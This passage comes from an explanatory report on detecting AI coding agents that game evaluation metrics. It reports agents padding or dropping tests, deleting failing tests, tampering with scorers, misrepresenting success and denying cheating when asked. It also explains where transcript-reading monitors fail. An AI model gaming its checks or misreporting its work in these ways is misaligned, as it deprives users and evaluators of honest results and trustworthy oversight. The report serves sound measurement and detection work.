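That limitation matters less for changed units, because the main question is whether the work improved. The choice of outcome matters more. Fu and colleagues keep the repaired system running under fresh traffic and either restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, so a repair that looked successful for a minute can still fail. They also cite a finding that 7.8% of patches submitted to the programming benchmark SWE-bench counted as correct but failed the developers' own test suite. Even tests that an agent can't alter may be too narrow to show whether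 it solved the problem.

### How well detectors read transcripts

A transcript can show that an agent skipped a test after failing to fix it, but a count can't. Long transcripts are slow to read, so evaluators increasingly use language models as judges. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models score each transcript for specific kinds of cheating, with a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating. CAISI doesn't give the system's precision (the share of flagged runs that involve cheating) or its recall (the share of all cheating runs that it flags).

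Other researchers have measured both, with very different results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four models as judges on 1,577 coding runs, a little over a third of which involved reward hacking. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript and the outcome, but no record of how the grader had produced the score. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used 517 artificial transcripts, 249 of them honest, which an AI agent wrote and three software engineers reviewed.

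The table calculates most of the precision figures from other published numbers. The figure for *BenchShield* assumes equal numbers of honest and cheating runs.

| Study and judge | Precision | Recall | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 | 75% | 82% | About 1% |
| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 87% | 4.7% |
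| The same study, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 81% | 84% | 11.1% |
| The same study, Qwen3 235B | 92% | 67% | 3.5% |
| *BenchShield*, one model | 36% | 35% | 62.5% |
| Deshpande and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | Very low | None |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and definitions of cheating. The *EvilGenie* figures are based on about a dozen cases. *EvilGenie* reviewed the runs that an automatic check had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so the true recall could be lower.

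Context probably explains some of the variation. The judge in *EvilGenie* examined short programs, where stored answers are easy to spot. The judge in *BenchShield* had to work out from a transcript whether an action had affected the score, and did worse than chance. CAISI found that its reviewers became more reliable when they also had the intended solution, the result of the task, clear rules, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. To detect a changed unit, a reviewer would likewise need to know how the score works, what qualifies as a unit, and the counts at the start and end of the run.

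Comparing runs also helps. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45% when Deshpande and colleagues gave it one transcript at a time and 63% when they gave it groups of transcripts. Comparison should be particularly useful for detecting changed units, because a reviewer may think forty new tests are reasonable without knowing that other agents needed only ten for the same task.

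The judges in that study also often made the mistake of clearing a transcript because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. The agent that built the C compiler announced that it was adding more tests, so such a judge might have missed the padding. Evaluators cannot rely on asking the agent either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

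### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

A judge's precision falls when cheating is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Suppose a judge with the same error rates as Kimi K2.5 in the table reviews 1,000 sessions, 20 of which involve cheating. It would flag about 17 of the 20, but also about 46 of the 980 honest sessions. Only 27% of the sessions it flagged would involve cheating, compared with 91% in the study that tested Kimi K2.5.

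The real figure could be lower still, because the researchers chose the judges' instructions and thresholds using the same runs they report results on. The frequency of unit changes is also unknown and may be well above or below 2%.

A judge that raises many false alarms can still help decide which sessions a person should read first. In this example, someone who read the 63 flagged sessions would find 17 of the 20 real cases and could skip the other 937 sessions. Using the flags to penalise agents automatically would be much riskier, because most of the penalties would fall on honest work.

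### Environments with planted loopholes

Evaluators don't need a judge if they plant a loophole and record whether an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did this in 21 text games by giving agents access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, agents could find the hidden answer, exploit a bug in the rules, or read or alter an opponent's instructions. Twelve models played each game in five runs of three games.

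Average hack rates ranged from 8.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's behaviour with one loophole did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs, 8%, and the highest rate of altering an opponent's instructions, 31.4%. These results therefore can't show how often the same models would pad or drop units.

The hack rate is the share of runs with a hack in at least one of their three games. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game, its hack rate would be 27%. A benchmark with more games per run would report a higher rate for the same agent.

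The study also reports a "hack-free win rate", the share of games won among those in which the agent didn't hack. This rate is itself an average over games that the agent selects. Most models hacked more often in harder games, so excluding hacked games probably makes the remaining set easier.

Suppose an agent playing honestly would win 45 of 50 easy games and 15 of 50 hard ones, or 60% overall. If it hacks in 40 of the hard games and wins 3 of the other 10, its hack-free win rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Dividing the 48 wins by all 100 games gives 48%, which assumes the agent would have lost every hacked game. If it would have won all 40, the figure would be 88%. The agent's honest win rate must lie between 48% and 88%, and the published rate alone can't narrow that range.

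In the games with a hidden answer, o3 had the highest win rate in hack-free runs, 74%, but it hacked in 29.1% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73% of its hack-free runs and hacked in only 1.8% of its runs. The 1-point difference doesn't show that o3 was the better player, because the two averages cover different games.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a larger comparison of current models called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company chooses the scenarios, so an agent can't change that part of the denominator. In results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%, and that the confidence intervals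 are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

None of these studies reports a separate rate for changing the unit. Gray Swan's score combines several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries set for the task. Deshpande and colleagues have the most detailed list, with 54 types of reward hack. It includes deleting failing tests, which is dropping, but not splitting tests or adding easy ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 incidents from user complaints into categories such as "metric spoofing" (87 incidents) and "test tampering" (45), but it also has no category for changed units. Those two categories may include some cases, but users are unlikely to report a change they can't see.

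An evaluator could test for a changed unit by planting a loophole. For example, the evaluator could give an agent 100 fixed tasks and a "skip" command, then randomly vary whether skipped tasks count as failures or are dropped from the average. If the agent skips 5 tasks under the first rule and 30 under the second, the scoring rule caused the difference. The same design would work for adding tests or splitting pull requests, and it doesn't require guessing what the agent intended.

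### Good practice that looks like gaming

Programmers have good reasons to write short functions, submit small pull requests and ask about unclear instructions. If a detector flagged all of these, an agent trained against it might write one enormous function or guess what the user meant. The detector should check whether the new units help anyone apart from the agent being scored.

| Change | Evidence that it is useful | Evidence that it serves the score |
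|---|---|---|
| Smaller functions | Each has a clear purpose, and a programmer can test or reuse it separately. | A reader has to open every piece to understand any of them. |
| Smaller pull requests | The program works after each one, and the team can undo any of them separately. | Reviewers have to read the whole series before they can judge the first. |
| Clarifying questions | The request has more than one reasonable meaning, and the reply affects the work. | The request or the files already contain the answer. |
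| Extra tests | They catch faults that the earlier tests missed. | They pass however badly the program works. |

Evaluators can test for some changes to the unit directly. For example, to check whether new tests are useful, they can plant 50 small bugs in a program and count how many the old and new test suites catch. If the old suite catches 30 and the new one catches 42, the extra tests are worth having, regardless of their effect on the pass rate. If both catch 30, the extra tests have probably added little besides more passing results.

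To test whether an agent asks clarifying questions because requests are ambiguous, an evaluator can write 100 clear requests and 100 ambiguous ones, with easy and hard tasks in both groups. An agent that asks about 5 of the clear requests and 60 of the ambiguous ones is responding to ambiguity. If it asks about 40 in each group, and nearly all of those are hard tasks, it is more likely to be avoiding difficult work. It might also have trouble understanding hard tasks, so the evaluator should check whether the answers help it finish them.

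The pattern of changes can also be informative. A programmer who splits tests to make them clearer has no reason to split only the passing ones, and a preference for small pull requests would not usually begin in the week that a bonus starts. Neither clue is conclusive, because new management might introduce a bonus and better working methods at the same time.

Human reviewers also disagree about such cases. The engineers who checked transcripts for Deshpande and colleagues rejected more examples in subjective categories, such as code that games complexity measures. When the researchers ran the same model three times, its verdicts on coding-style manipulation agreed only 70% of the time. Whether a programmer has split a function too finely is a similar question, so a single judge's opinion is weak evidence.

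Evaluators often don't need to determine the agent's motives. CAISI's *Background* argues that measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model understood or intended. If an agent splits a function for good reasons, the evaluator can keep the new code and still calculate complexity with the pieces merged. Rescoring honest work has little downside, whereas rejecting it or training an agent to avoid it can do real harm. Motives matter more when deciding whether to trust the agent with other work.

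### What fixed units cost

Fixed units work best when the evaluator knows in advance what the work will involve. An agent that plans a research project or investigates a fault often has to discover the subtasks as it goes. Suppose an evaluator lists ten subtasks, and the agent realises that three are unnecessary. If it rightly skips them, it scores only 7 out of 10, so it has to do useless work to get full marks.

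Scoring only the final result avoids that problem but loses information. In Incident-Arena, an agent that finds a fault and repairs most of it scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass rate doesn't show where agents fail, so they also sort the failures by cause. Counting persistent refusals as failures also has a drawback, because the score then combines an agent's skill with the strictness of its safeguards.

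A small number of large tasks also gives an imprecise score. With 20 independent tasks and a pass rate of 64%, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Dividing each task into ten subtasks would produce 200 results, but the score would be less precise than one from 200 independent tasks, because one early mistake can make all ten subtasks fail.

One compromise is to fix the credit for each assigned task and let the agent divide the work. If a task is worth 10 points, the agent can plan 5 subtasks or 50, and splitting a subtask only divides its points. The agent shouldn't decide how many points each subtask gets, since it could give 9 of the 10 to the easy parts. A reviewer could do this after seeing the plan but before seeing any results. Abandoned subtasks would keep their points in the denominator unless the reviewer agreed that they were unnecessary. Every task takes reviewer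 time, so this is more practical for a few long projects than for thousands of short ones.
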